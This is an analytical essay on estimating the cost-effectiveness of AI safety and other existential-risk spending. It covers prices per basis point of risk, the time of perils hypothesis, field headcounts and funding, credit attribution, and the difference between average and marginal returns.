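| From 1 to 0 | From 45% to 100% | About 5,500 basis points |

On the evaluator's own assumptions, the step from 12 to 11 is worth about £41 trillion and the first step is worth almost nothing, so the average of £30 billion is a poor estimate of either.

A donor who can lower only this century's risk needs the v/r calculation instead. The evaluator assumes 12.5 billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, surviving this century is worth six centuries, or 75 billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point then saves 7.5 million lives, worth £37.5 billion, so the evaluator's answer is about right, but by coincidence. If the risk instead dropped to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, the same cut would be worth about £34 trillion, some 900 times as much.

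### If the danger soon passes

Many people who think the risk is high this century also expect it to fall later. On this view, known as the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* gives a formula for the value of reducing this century's risk if the hypothesis is true. The table applies the formula to a reduction from 20% to 18%, with values in centuries of human life.

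| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts only this century and the later risk is tiny, S is close to one for any date that isn't extremely remote, so reducing this century's risk reduces the total risk up to that date by almost the same amount. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is so unlikely to survive it that the level of risk afterwards hardly matters.

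*High risk, low reward* finds the hypothesis poorly supported. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Some economists expect richer societies to spend so much more on safety that risk eventually falls towards zero. But their model ties risk to consumption, whereas the feared catastrophes from AI and engineered pathogens come from technological progress. However, the paper leaves aside a possibility that matters a great deal for AI safety, which is that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks.

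*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a published criticism, argues that superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity passes through once, whereas nuclear war is a risk for as long as the weapons exist. If people survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, or if it turns out to be impossible, they won't face the same risk again every century. The essay puts the probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. S would then be at least that high, so cutting risk by a basis point this century would add at least a twentieth or a tenth of a basis point to the probability of long-run survival. That is a substantial discount, but far smaller than the one a permanent risk of 1 in 6 implies.

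The essay also objects to using a constant extinction rate when nobody knows the rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible would get a 0.4% chance of surviving 10,000 years by averaging the two rates. She should instead average the two survival chances, which gives 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

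A modest chance of lasting safety is therefore enough to account for most of the expected future. This seems to be the decisive weakness in assuming by default that risk stays high permanently. Bostrom's calculation also depends on some chance that risk falls very low, but the donor's project does not have to cause that fall.

Mathers (2025) asked for replies in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, and Ryan Greenblatt pointed to the time of perils hypothesis and an earlier response by Carl Shulman. Nobody knows how low the later risk could go. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* suggests about 1 in 1 million per century once humanity has reached a stable state. At that rate, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving another million years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a billion. A claim about cumulative risk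 therefore needs an end date as well.

A donor choosing between AI safety and biosecurity can mostly ignore this dispute, because she has to multiply a one-basis-point reduction in this century's risk by about the same S in either case. The dispute matters when she compares either cause with global health.

### Spending over the same period

A cost estimate has to count spending over the same years as the risk. One estimate of the value of preventing extinction counts only people who are already alive. It assumes there are 7.6 billion of them, with an average of 32.5 years left to live, so extinction would mean the loss of 247 billion years of life. It also assumes that the risk is 1% over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion every year would remove 1% of that risk.

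Spending $100 billion over the century lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99%, or by one basis point. The price per basis point is the same for a single year, since $1 billion takes a hundredth of a basis point off that year's risk of one basis point. That $1 billion saves about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 each. The estimate itself used uncertain inputs and had a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life. Its mean effect of 330,000 years of life per $1 billion implies only about $3,000, because the mean of an uncertain cost is higher than the cost at the mean effect.

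Someone who mistakenly compared one year's $1 billion with the whole century's basis-point reduction would get a cost of $40 per year of life. Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities. The spending would therefore look more than twice as cost-effective as those charities, when it is about 40 times less cost-effective if only benefits to people now alive are counted.

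Greaves and MacAskill's claim about AI also links $1 billion to the removal of 1% of a century's risk, but their $1 billion is the total cost. If the baseline risk is 1%, that comes to $1 billion per basis point instead of $100 billion.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones matches the period of spending to the period of risk. He values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about a year's output per person. Depending on how well the spending works, that could justify spending 5% of output a year for two decades if the risk occurs during those decades. Spread over a century, the same sum would be 1% a year.

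The timing of the risk also affects the cost of reducing it. If all of the 1% risk in the earlier estimate fell within the next 20 years, each of those years would carry five basis points. If $1 billion removed a hundredth of one year's risk, the cost would be $20 billion per basis point instead of $100 billion. Money spent after the 20 years would not reduce this risk at all.

### Other risks in the same century and later

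Independent dangers shrink an AI project's effect on total risk, as in the earlier example of a 90% risk from other causes, because the fall in AI risk has to be multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others. Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 1 in 6 overall imply a risk of about 7.4% from everything else, so for a project that lowers AI risk from 10% to 9%:

0.01 × (1 − 0.074) = 0.0093, or 93 basis points instead of 100

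This raises the price per basis point by only 8%. If the other risks came to 50%, the price would double.

Other risks can greatly change a cost estimate that counts benefits over many centuries. Thorstad reworks the calculation behind the pandemic estimate that Greaves and MacAskill borrowed, in which $250 billion removes 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. The original calculation assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. At the highest biological risk it considered, 2% per century, a year of life cost 12.5 cents. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% in every century, the cost rises to $50, even if the single $250 billion payment lowers biological risk permanently. If the payment lowers biological risk only this century, the cost is $250, which is worse than the global health benchmark. But if the danger ends with this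 century and humanity then lasts the full million years, the cost of the same one-century reduction returns to 12.5 cents per year of life.

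## Dividing a whole field's results by its spending

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere estimates the average cost-effectiveness of all AI safety work so far, using four rough ranges.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
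| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 |

price per basis point = (people × yearly cost × years) / basis points removed

Values near the middle of the last three ranges are 1,700 people, each working 4.6 years at about $100,000 a year, which comes to roughly $800 million. If that spending removed 30 basis points of risk, each basis point cost about $27 million, which is Sempere's median estimate. His range runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Taking the most favourable end of every input would give about $300,000, and the least favourable about $10.5 billion, but all four inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

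Sempere admits that he has little evidence for these inputs. He reasoned that the field's effect on the risk was not completely insignificant but was definitely below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable maximum. For the number of people, he started from 80,000 Hours' estimate that 100 to 800 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. He then raised the top of the range to 10,000 to allow for growth and for relevant research that goes by another name.

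He starts with the whole field because he finds the total easier to judge than one person's share. To value a single researcher directly, he would need the chance that her research agenda is sound, and then the chance that her work makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. The second number is too small for anyone to have much intuition about it. This argument is only half convincing, because a fall of one percentage point may be easier to picture than a fall of one millionth, but nobody has observed either. A better reason to start with the total is that it limits individual claims. Without that limit, hundreds of separate estimates, each plausible, can add up to removing more risk than there was.

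SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the review, doubted all four inputs: it suspected that the field had removed more risk, and that it had fewer people, who had worked for much less time and cost more each. Only the last of these corrections would raise the price. If each were a factor of two, the price would fall to a quarter of Sempere's figure.

### All the money over all the risk

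Sempere's other average is for future spending. He assumes that funders of existential risk work have $3 billion to $15 billion, that the risk from all sources over roughly the next hundred years is 7% to 30%, and that spending all the money would eliminate it. For example, $10 billion and a 20% risk would give $5 million per basis point. His mean is about $5.4 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

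This calculation doesn't measure what the money can achieve. If another billionaire doubled the total, the price would double too, even though no project had become more expensive. If everyone decided that the risk was twice as high, the price would halve. The figure is the average price at which funders' money would cover the whole job, so it is a target rather than a forecast. Sempere uses it as an ambitious threshold at or below which funders should be eager to pay.

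The two averages suggest that the money would not be enough at past prices. At $27 million per basis point, $15 billion would remove 5.6 percentage points of risk and $3 billion would remove 1.1, both less than the 7% at the bottom of his range. The comparison is rough, because the $27 million is for AI safety alone and the 7% covers every existential risk.

### What counts as spending

Newer counts narrow the range of 300 to 10,000 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff organisation by organisation and estimates that 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total in 2022 was 400. The estimates draw on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, but the final figures are what the author calls an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that the new version had raised the figures for earlier years,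 and inferred that the true present number might be 50–100% higher than the estimate, or up to 2,200 people. That inference is shaky, because part of the rise came from a new assumption that every organisation has always had its present staff. But readers also named organisations that the search had missed.

The counts differ most for AI companies. The 2025 analysis finds 105 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, including 25 at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 at those three companies and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, eight times as many as in the 2025 analysis. Much of the gap probably comes from how "safety" is defined. The 2025 analysis includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety, interpretability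 or governance, whereas Mentat points out that Olson's total comes without a definition of the term and could mix alignment research with content moderation and policy.

Headcounts also leave out computing power. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Six percent of every $1 billion spent on research computing is $60 million, the cost of 600 researchers at $100,000 each.

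Spending by government institutes is easier to estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $89 million. The government has since promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The 2025 staff count lists only 50 technical staff at the institute.

Whether to include these costs depends on who is asking. A philanthropist does not pay the salaries of Google DeepMind's staff, so she can leave those salaries out if she also leaves out whatever risk the staff removed. Somebody asking whether society has spent its resources well has to include them. The same goes for the work of volunteers, students and academics on university salaries, which costs donors little but uses time that these people could have spent on something else.

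Philanthropic spending has grown quickly. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders whose giving adds up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. It warns that some of this money is counted twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another. Its 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI programme covers the safety of AI models but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

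These sums are commitments, and organisations often spend them over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Much of the 2026 total will pay for work that nobody has done yet, so it would be a mistake to divide the risk removed so far by that total.

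Even so, the grants suggest that Sempere's cost per person is too low, as SoGive suspected. At $150,000 each, the 1,100 people in the 2025 count would cost $165 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that in 2025, even though it funds only part of the field. Multi-year grants explain some of the difference, and computing, offices, events and people missing from the count presumably explain much of the rest.

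An average over past work must also include all past spending. Dividing everything the field has achieved by one year's budget would make the cost look several times too low. How large past spending is relative to the current budget depends on how fast the field has grown. If staff numbers have risen steadily by 21% a year, as the 2025 analysis estimates for technical researchers, all the work done so far equals about five years of work by the present staff. At 40% a year, the rate at which the total rose from 400 to 1,100, it equals about three years.

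The table below uses four years and assumes the field has removed 30 basis points of risk, the figure that roughly reproduces Sempere's median. The last row adds the $550 million from philanthropists in 2025, the $89 million for the British institute, and 373 company staff at an assumed $500,000 each. It leaves out the companies' spending on computing.

| Whose costs count | Cost per year | Total so far | Price per basis point |
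|---|---|---|---|
| 600 technical researchers at $100,000 | $60 million | $240 million | $8 million |
| All 1,100 people in the 2025 count at $150,000 | $165 million | $660 million | $22 million |
| Philanthropy, the British institute and company safety staff | $830 million | $3.3 billion | $110 million |

The last price is probably too high, because spending has grown faster than staff, and four years of spending at the 2025 level would exceed what the field has actually spent. Still, the choice of definition changes the price by a factor of about 14. Sempere's range for the risk removed is much wider, spanning a factor of 200, so better accounting alone would not settle what removing a basis point of risk has cost.

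The table also makes the field look too cost-effective under the narrow definition, because it attributes all 30 basis points of risk reduction to 600 researchers, including any that company or government staff achieved. An estimate that excludes a group's spending should also exclude its results, but nobody knows how to divide the results between groups.

### Who removed the risk

Safety work usually reduces risk only if several parties all succeed. In a review of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens argues that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and AI companies adopt the results. Suppose a laboratory invents a test for dangerous AI systems and a campaign group gets a law passed that requires it. Each spends $100 million, the law removes 10 basis points of risk, and neither would have achieved anything alone. Each can truthfully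 say that the reduction would not have happened without it, and claim a cost of $10 million per basis point. But together they spent $200 million, so the combined cost was $20 million per basis point.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this double counting. It credits each contributor with the average amount that contributor adds by joining, taken across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Whichever of the laboratory and the campaign group joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 10 basis points. Each therefore gets credit for five, and the shares add up to the 10 they produced together.

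Comparing the world with and without each contributor can also give too little credit. If the laboratory and a rival would each have invented the test anyway, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley value still divides the credit between them. Sempere considers calculating it exactly "even more impossible" than a randomised trial of whole worlds, because it would need a separate world for every combination of contributors. As a rough substitute, he suggests reducing a claim in proportion to the number of people or steps that success required.

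Working from the top down also avoids double counting within the field, because it treats the whole field as a single contributor. It doesn't settle how to divide credit between the field and people outside it. Legislators, journalists and company engineers who have never thought of themselves as part of AI safety may also have been necessary to what the field achieved.

Some of the work would have happened without the field. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, so they would have paid for part of the research now credited to the field. If safety research as a whole has removed 60 basis points of risk, and half of that reduction would have happened anyway, the field deserves credit for 30. Where the field only made research happen sooner, it should get credit only for the risk reduced by having that research sooner.

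Funders face a similar problem among themselves. In an example from *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, two funders both like project A best, but the first likes C least, while the second prefers C to B. The second funder will pay for C if the first pays for A, and for A if the first gives nothing. The first funder's grant to A therefore causes C to happen, so she should judge the grant by the merits of C.

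The field may also have raised the risk. Sempere says that the rationality community, an online movement that has long discussed the dangers of AI, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Warnings that AI will be powerful can also attract people who want that power. Dickens agrees that talk of AI's importance has encouraged people to build it. He also thinks that AI companies' policy spending is mostly counterproductive, because the companies mostly argue against safety regulation. If he is right, counting that spending as safety work would both increase the field's total spending and reduce its total results.

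Sempere models only the positive part of the field's effect because he considers technical research relatively harmless, and he suggests that any damage from drawing attention to AI is already done. Leaving out the harm is reasonable when considering future grants, though it assumes that more attention can do no more damage, but a judgment of the field's record has to count past damage in full.

Suppose the field spent $800 million, with a 70% chance that it removed 60 basis points of risk and a 30% chance that it added 40. The expected reduction is 42 minus 12, or 30 basis points, at about $27 million each. Ignoring the possible harm would give 42 basis points at about $19 million each. If the bad case added 140 basis points instead of 40, the expected reduction would be zero and the cost per basis point would be undefined.

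### One model, two headlines

Sempere's model of past AI safety work also produces two averages that differ by a factor of nearly 13,000. Its mean cost is about $94 billion per basis point, while its mean benefit is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7 million per basis point. Someone hostile to the field could quote the first figure, which is far above the highest price at which Sempere would consider funding anything, and a fundraiser could quote the second.

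This is because a cost per basis point is spending divided by an uncertain reduction in risk. As the reduction approaches zero, the cost per basis point grows without limit. Suppose again that the field spent $800 million, and that three reductions are equally likely.

| Risk removed | Price per basis point | Basis points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 basis points | $4 million | 0.25 |
| 30 basis points | $27 million | 0.0375 |
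| 0.01 basis points | $80 billion | 0.0000125 |
| **Mean** | **$27 billion** | **0.096** |

The mean benefit of 0.096 basis points per million dollars equals about $10 million per basis point. Changing the worst case from 0.01 basis points to 0.001 makes no practical difference, since the field achieved almost nothing either way. But it raises the mean price tenfold, to $267 billion per basis point, while barely changing the mean benefit.

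If C is the cost and R is the reduction, and R is positive, the mean of C/R is always at least as large as one divided by the mean of R/C. The two are equal only if the ratio is certain. Sempere's forward-looking average has much narrower ranges, so its two versions are close together, at $5.4 million and $3.5 million.

The $94 billion mean is probably not a stable estimate. Sempere says he often represents uncertain probabilities with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between zero and one. Suppose he fitted such a curve so that the reduction has a 90% chance of lying between 0.01% and 2%. Combined with bell curves on a logarithmic scale for the other inputs, this comes close to reproducing his published mean and median benefit. But the curve gives about a 1 in 500 chance that the field removed less than a hundredth of a basis point, and it makes still smaller reductions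 likely enough that the true mean cost per basis point is infinite. A simulation drawing random cases would still produce a finite mean, but that mean would depend mostly on the few smallest reductions it drew. His published standard deviation, about $70 trillion per basis point, is 750 times the mean, as we would expect if a handful of cases had produced nearly all of that mean.

If harm is possible, averaging prices can go wrong in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of harm, the price is $13 million per basis point if the field helps and minus $20 million if it does harm. The weighted average is about $3 million, so the chance of harm makes the field look cheaper.

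A donor with a fixed sum should use the mean benefit, as with the single uncertain project earlier. On Sempere's figures, $70 million spent at the field's average rate would reduce risk by 9.5 basis points in expectation. The donor should also look at the median price of $27 million, because there is an even chance that the field's real price was higher.

The mean benefit is more than three times the median because it depends heavily on the most successful cases. The top of that range is 2%, which Sempere chose by instinct, and halving it would roughly halve the mean benefit. The model also seems to draw the size of the field and the risk removed independently, so a field of 300 people is as likely to have removed two percentage points as a field of 10,000. If the smaller field did so, a basis point would have cost about $700,000. If small fields usually achieve less than large ones, such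 low costs are rarer than the model implies, and the $7 million figure is too low.

### What an average can settle

One can judge whether the field was worth building by comparing the average cost of a reduction in risk with what that reduction is worth. Shulman and Thornley's valuation of a lower risk of global catastrophe over ten years works out at about $65 billion per basis point. At that value, even the $3.3 billion in the widest definition of the field would have been worth spending if it removed a twentieth of a basis point. Risks later in the century matter less to people alive now, but if a basis point of existential risk were worth only a tenth as much, removing half a basis point would be enough. The remaining argument against the field is that it increased the risk, in which case it was not worth building at any price. For judging whether the field was worth building, investigating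 that possible harm would be more useful than finding out whether the field removed 20 basis points or 40.

Averages are also useful for checking other claims. The charity that says it can remove 0.1 percentage points of risk for $10 million is claiming a rate of $1 million per basis point. At that rate, the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would remove 18 percentage points, more than the whole of Ord's 10% risk from AI. The charity may be right, but only if it reduces risk by much more per dollar than the field does on average.

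The same check works for careers. If 1,100 people working for the equivalent of four years removed 30 basis points, or 3,000 microdooms, each removed about 0.7 microdooms a year on average. A student who expects to remove 50 a year therefore expects to be about 70 times as effective as the average. She could be right, since Sempere allows that most of the field's impact may come from a few exceptional people, but she would need some reason to think she is one of them.

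## From the average to the next dollar

The best-known illustration of the gap between average and marginal cost comes from the stool guaiac test, a cheap test for colon cancer. It detects blood, which a growing cancer can leave in the stool. The American Cancer Society used to recommend taking the test six times, and in 1975 Neuhauser and Lewicki asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what the sixth test added.

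Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, reconstructs their calculation for 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer. Each test finds 11 of every 12 cancers that the earlier tests missed.

| Tests taken | Cancers found in total | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per cancer found by the latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.96 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
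| 4 | 71.997 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | 71.9997 | $2,267 | $4.7 million |
| 6 | 72 | $2,441 | $47.1 million |

Six tests find practically every cancer at an average of $2,441 per cancer found, which seems low. But the first five leave almost nothing to find, so the sixth finds only about 0.0003 of a cancer, at a total cost of $12,494. For each person who takes it, the sixth test costs $1.25 and lowers the chance of an undetected cancer by 1 in 38 million.

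Baker recommends adding tests as long as the figure in the last column is below the value of finding a cancer. By this rule, someone who would pay $50,000 to find one, about the price of a year of kidney dialysis at the time, would stop after three tests, and someone who would pay $1 million would stop after four. Judged by average cost, all six tests would easily be worth doing. The American Cancer Society reduced its recommended number after the article came out.

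Economists argued for years about the $47 million. Brown and Burrows (1990) subtitled their paper *The sixth stool guaiac test* "$47 Million that never was", and in the same issue Gatsonis (1990), in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, suggested moving on to new grounds. The figure is fragile because it assumes that a cancer missed once is as likely as any other to show up on the next test. Later researchers doubted this because some cancers may never bleed. If the one in 12 cancers that the first test misses are all of that kind, the other five tests find nothing. But if each test finds half of the remaining cancers instead of 11 in 12, the sixth finds about 1.1. If the test costs the same, that is about $11,000 per cancer found, less than five times the average, compared with more than 19,000 times the average under the original figures. The average barely differs between these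 last two cases, so it is a poor guide to the next test's cost per cancer found.

### How the two figures are related

The link between average and marginal cost-effectiveness is the elasticity, the percentage rise in total risk reduction from a 1% rise in spending:

marginal cost-effectiveness = elasticity × average cost-effectiveness

To see why, let S be total spending, R(S) the total risk reduction it buys, and R′(S) the reduction that one more dollar buys. The average is R(S) / S and the elasticity is R′(S) × S / R(S). For any returns curve, multiplying them gives R′(S), the marginal figure. The price per basis point is the inverse of the risk reduction per dollar, so the price of the next basis point is the average price divided by the elasticity.

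In the invented example near the start, a field had spent $1 billion to remove 200 basis points, and the next $100 million would remove five more. That would raise spending by 10% and the total reduction by 2.5%, so the elasticity is 0.25. The next basis point therefore costs $20 million, four times the average of $5 million. For the sixth stool test, the elasticity is about 0.00005.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of AI safety work. But if returns diminish, so that each dollar buys no more than the one before it, we at least know which way each average errs. Every dollar already spent bought at least as much as the next dollar will, so the average over past spending cannot be lower than the marginal figure. Every dollar in a planned sum will buy at most as much as the first of them, so the average over the planned sum cannot be higher. If P is the planned sum, then:

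(R(S + P) − R(S)) / P ≤ R′(S) ≤ R(S) / S

Suppose four possible projects each cost $100 million and would reduce AI risk by 50, 20, 10 and 4 basis points, respectively. Funders have already paid for the best two and plan to pay for the others.

| | Basis points per $100 million | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two past projects | 35 | $2.9 million |
| The next project | 10 | $10 million |
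| Average of the two planned projects | 7 | $14.3 million |

A funder willing to pay up to $12 million per basis point would be wrong to expect more work to cost $2.9 million per basis point. She would also be wrong to reject both planned projects because they average $14.3 million per basis point, since the better one is worth funding on its own.

Sempere's median of $27 million per basis point is an average over past spending, so the next basis point will cost more if returns diminish. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is an average over a further $1 billion, so the next dollar should do at least as well as they assume.

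The proof applies to a single curve, but the curve can shift over time. Researchers can now run experiments on AI systems that didn't exist when the field began, and a dollar spent on those experiments might achieve more than an early dollar spent on theory. The past average would then understate what the next dollar can achieve, even if returns diminish within any one year.

### The logarithmic curve

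People usually guess that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same further reduction in risk. One online post used this assumption to estimate what a career in AI safety achieves. Its author called the post's models extremely naive and simple, and assumed that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The post's main model supposes that a workforce of 100,000 would be ideal and would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in total. If n is the number of workers, then:

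total reduction = 20 percentage points × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

With 350 people in the field, one more lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points divided by 350 × ln(100,000), or 49 microdooms.

The author did not calculate what those 350 people had already achieved, but by the same formula they would have lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, or 290 microdooms each. Extending the calculation to the rest of the ideal workforce gives all three quantities in the proof.

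| On the post's logarithmic curve | Microdooms per worker |
|---|---|
| Average of the 350 already in the field | 290 |
| One more worker | 49 |
| Average of the next 99,650 workers | 1 |

Another of the post's models assumes that 350 people have removed 10 percentage points of risk and that a tenth of them are responsible for nine-tenths of the effect. This gives a mean of 286 microdooms per person, about six times the 49 from the logarithmic curve. Both figures can be right, because the 286 is an average over work already done and the 49 is a marginal figure. The logarithmic curve implies almost the same average as this model. On that curve, the average is ln(350), or 5.9, times the marginal figure, so the elasticity is about 0.17.

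One reader found it odd that the average of 286 microdooms per worker doesn't depend on the size of the ideal workforce. It doesn't because it is the risk reduction achieved so far divided by the number of present workers. The marginal figure of 49 does depend on the ideal size, but only weakly. If it took 10 million workers to lower the risk by 20 points, adding one worker to the present workforce would avert 35 microdooms instead of 49.

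The post's remaining model spreads a reduction of 10 percentage points evenly over a planned expansion from 350 workers to 10,000, for an average of 10 microdooms per added worker. The logarithmic curve gives six for the same expansion.

The author concluded from these results that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. The agreement between the models is weak evidence for this, because they all assume that safety work can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. Sempere's most generous guess for everything the field has achieved is two percentage points, a fifth of what the post credits to 350 people. If instead 1,100 people have removed 30 basis points, as in the earlier estimate, they averted about 0.7 microdooms each per year. On a logarithmic curve that starts at one worker, the next person would avert a seventh of that, or about 0.1 a year, and would take about ten years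 to avert one microdoom. The cost per basis point would rise from an average of $22 million for those 1,100 people to about $154 million for the next person.

The factor of seven depends on where the curve starts. The post's formula gives a single worker no effect, which is an arbitrary choice. If S₀ is the amount of effort at which the work begins to have an effect, the elasticity is 1 / ln(S / S₀).

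| Growth since the work began to have an effect | Average divided by marginal |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 |

So even when a field has grown a millionfold, its average cost-effectiveness is only about 14 times its marginal cost-effectiveness. The gap was much larger for the stool tests because the earlier tests had already found almost all the cancers. AI safety could have a similarly large gap if research had already removed nearly all the risk it can, but few people in the field believe it has.

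### What a doubling buys

The same assumption underlies a method that 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three factors:

- scale, the good that solving the whole problem would do
- solvability, the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve
- neglectedness, the percentage by which one more dollar or worker increases the effort

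The product is the good that one more dollar or worker does. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay, objects that the percentage increase in effort appears in two of the factors and cancels out, so it adds no information. The algebra is correct, and the method is useful only if solvability stays roughly constant as a field grows, because then it can be estimated once and divided by the field's current spending. Solvability stays constant if returns to spending are logarithmic, but generally not otherwise.

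Each factor gets a score, and two extra points mean a tenfold difference. A solvability score of 8 means doubling the effort would solve the entire problem, 4 means it would solve 1%, and 0 means 0.01%. Wiblin gave AI risk a 4 in a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years at 1–10% and funding at $10 million a year, and estimated that doubling the effort would reduce "the size of the existing risk by around 1%". This wording is clearly relative, unlike that of the organisation's estimate for $100 million a year.

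Removing 1% of a risk of 1–10% is a reduction of one to ten basis points. If one year of doubled effort is enough to achieve it, the extra $10 million buys them at an average of $1 million to $10 million each. This is an average over a planned sum, so the next dollar does better. On a logarithmic curve:

price of the next basis point = ln(2) × present spending / basis points that a doubling removes

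Since ln(2) is about 0.69, the price is roughly $700,000 to $7 million. If the effort has to stay doubled for ten years to have that effect, the price is ten times as high.

The profile's scores imply a similar figure. 80,000 Hours equates a total score of 28 with a 0.001% reduction in existential risk, or ten microdooms, for each extra person. The profile's total is 27, which corresponds to about three microdooms per person. At $100,000 per person, that is about $3 million per basis point. The organisation calls such conversions extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

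If Wiblin's 1% is right and returns diminish, the existing $10 million a year must already have been removing at least 1% of the risk, or one to ten basis points, because the second $10 million cannot achieve more than the first. This is possible, since Sempere's range for the whole field runs from one to 200 basis points, but it is a substantial claim about a field that had barely started and had fewer than 100 people working in it.

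According to a footnote in *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours regards solvability as an elasticity. That elasticity measures progress as a share of the whole problem, but converting an average into a marginal figure requires one that measures it as a share of the progress made so far. Dividing the first by the share of the problem already solved gives the second. For example, if doubling the effort solves 1% of a problem, a 1% increase solves about 0.0144% of it. If the field has solved 5% so far, the second elasticity is 0.0144 / 0.05, or about 0.29. Two people who agree about what the next dollar will achieve can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the average, if one of them thinks the field has achieved ten times as much.

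### The 2017 estimate today

The eleven funders counted earlier gave about $550 million in 2025, 55 times Wiblin's 2017 figure of $10 million. On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar is now worth 1/55 as much as it was then, so the cost of the next basis point rises to between $38 million and $380 million. The $1.8 billion that the funders expect to give in 2026 would more than triple that cost. These estimates use Wiblin's baseline risk of 1–10%. For someone who now puts the risk at 20%, the lower end of each range would be half as high.

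The number of people has grown more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* still puts the risks of advanced AI first, and says that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which is roughly ten times as many as in 2017. Replying to *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff suggested a way to combine the two kinds of input:

effective resources = √(funding × talent)

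Suppose returns are logarithmic in effective resources, which are a product of funding and talent. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the value of another dollar depends only on how much money there already is, and likewise for workers. Since 2017, the value of the next dollar would have fallen by a factor of 55, and that of the next worker by a factor of only about ten. This may explain how a field can be short of good people and still have trouble spending its money well, though the formula is only a suggestion, and funding and talent overlap because most of the money pays for people.

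Philanthropy can also grow faster than total effort. 80,000 Hours counts only people and money aimed directly at a problem, and warns that doubling this direct effort achieves less when others are doing much of the work for their own reasons. If AI companies spend nine times as much on safety research as philanthropists do, doubling philanthropy raises total spending by only a tenth.

### Why the curve might be logarithmic

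The main argument for a logarithmic curve is that we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose solving it takes an unknown sum that is as likely to be between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. Every doubling of spending then has the same chance of solving it.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses this model to argue that problems rarely differ very much in solvability. It assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Most solvable problems are easier than that, and one doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times easier than the typical one. Wiblin's 1% for AI is at the bottom of this range.

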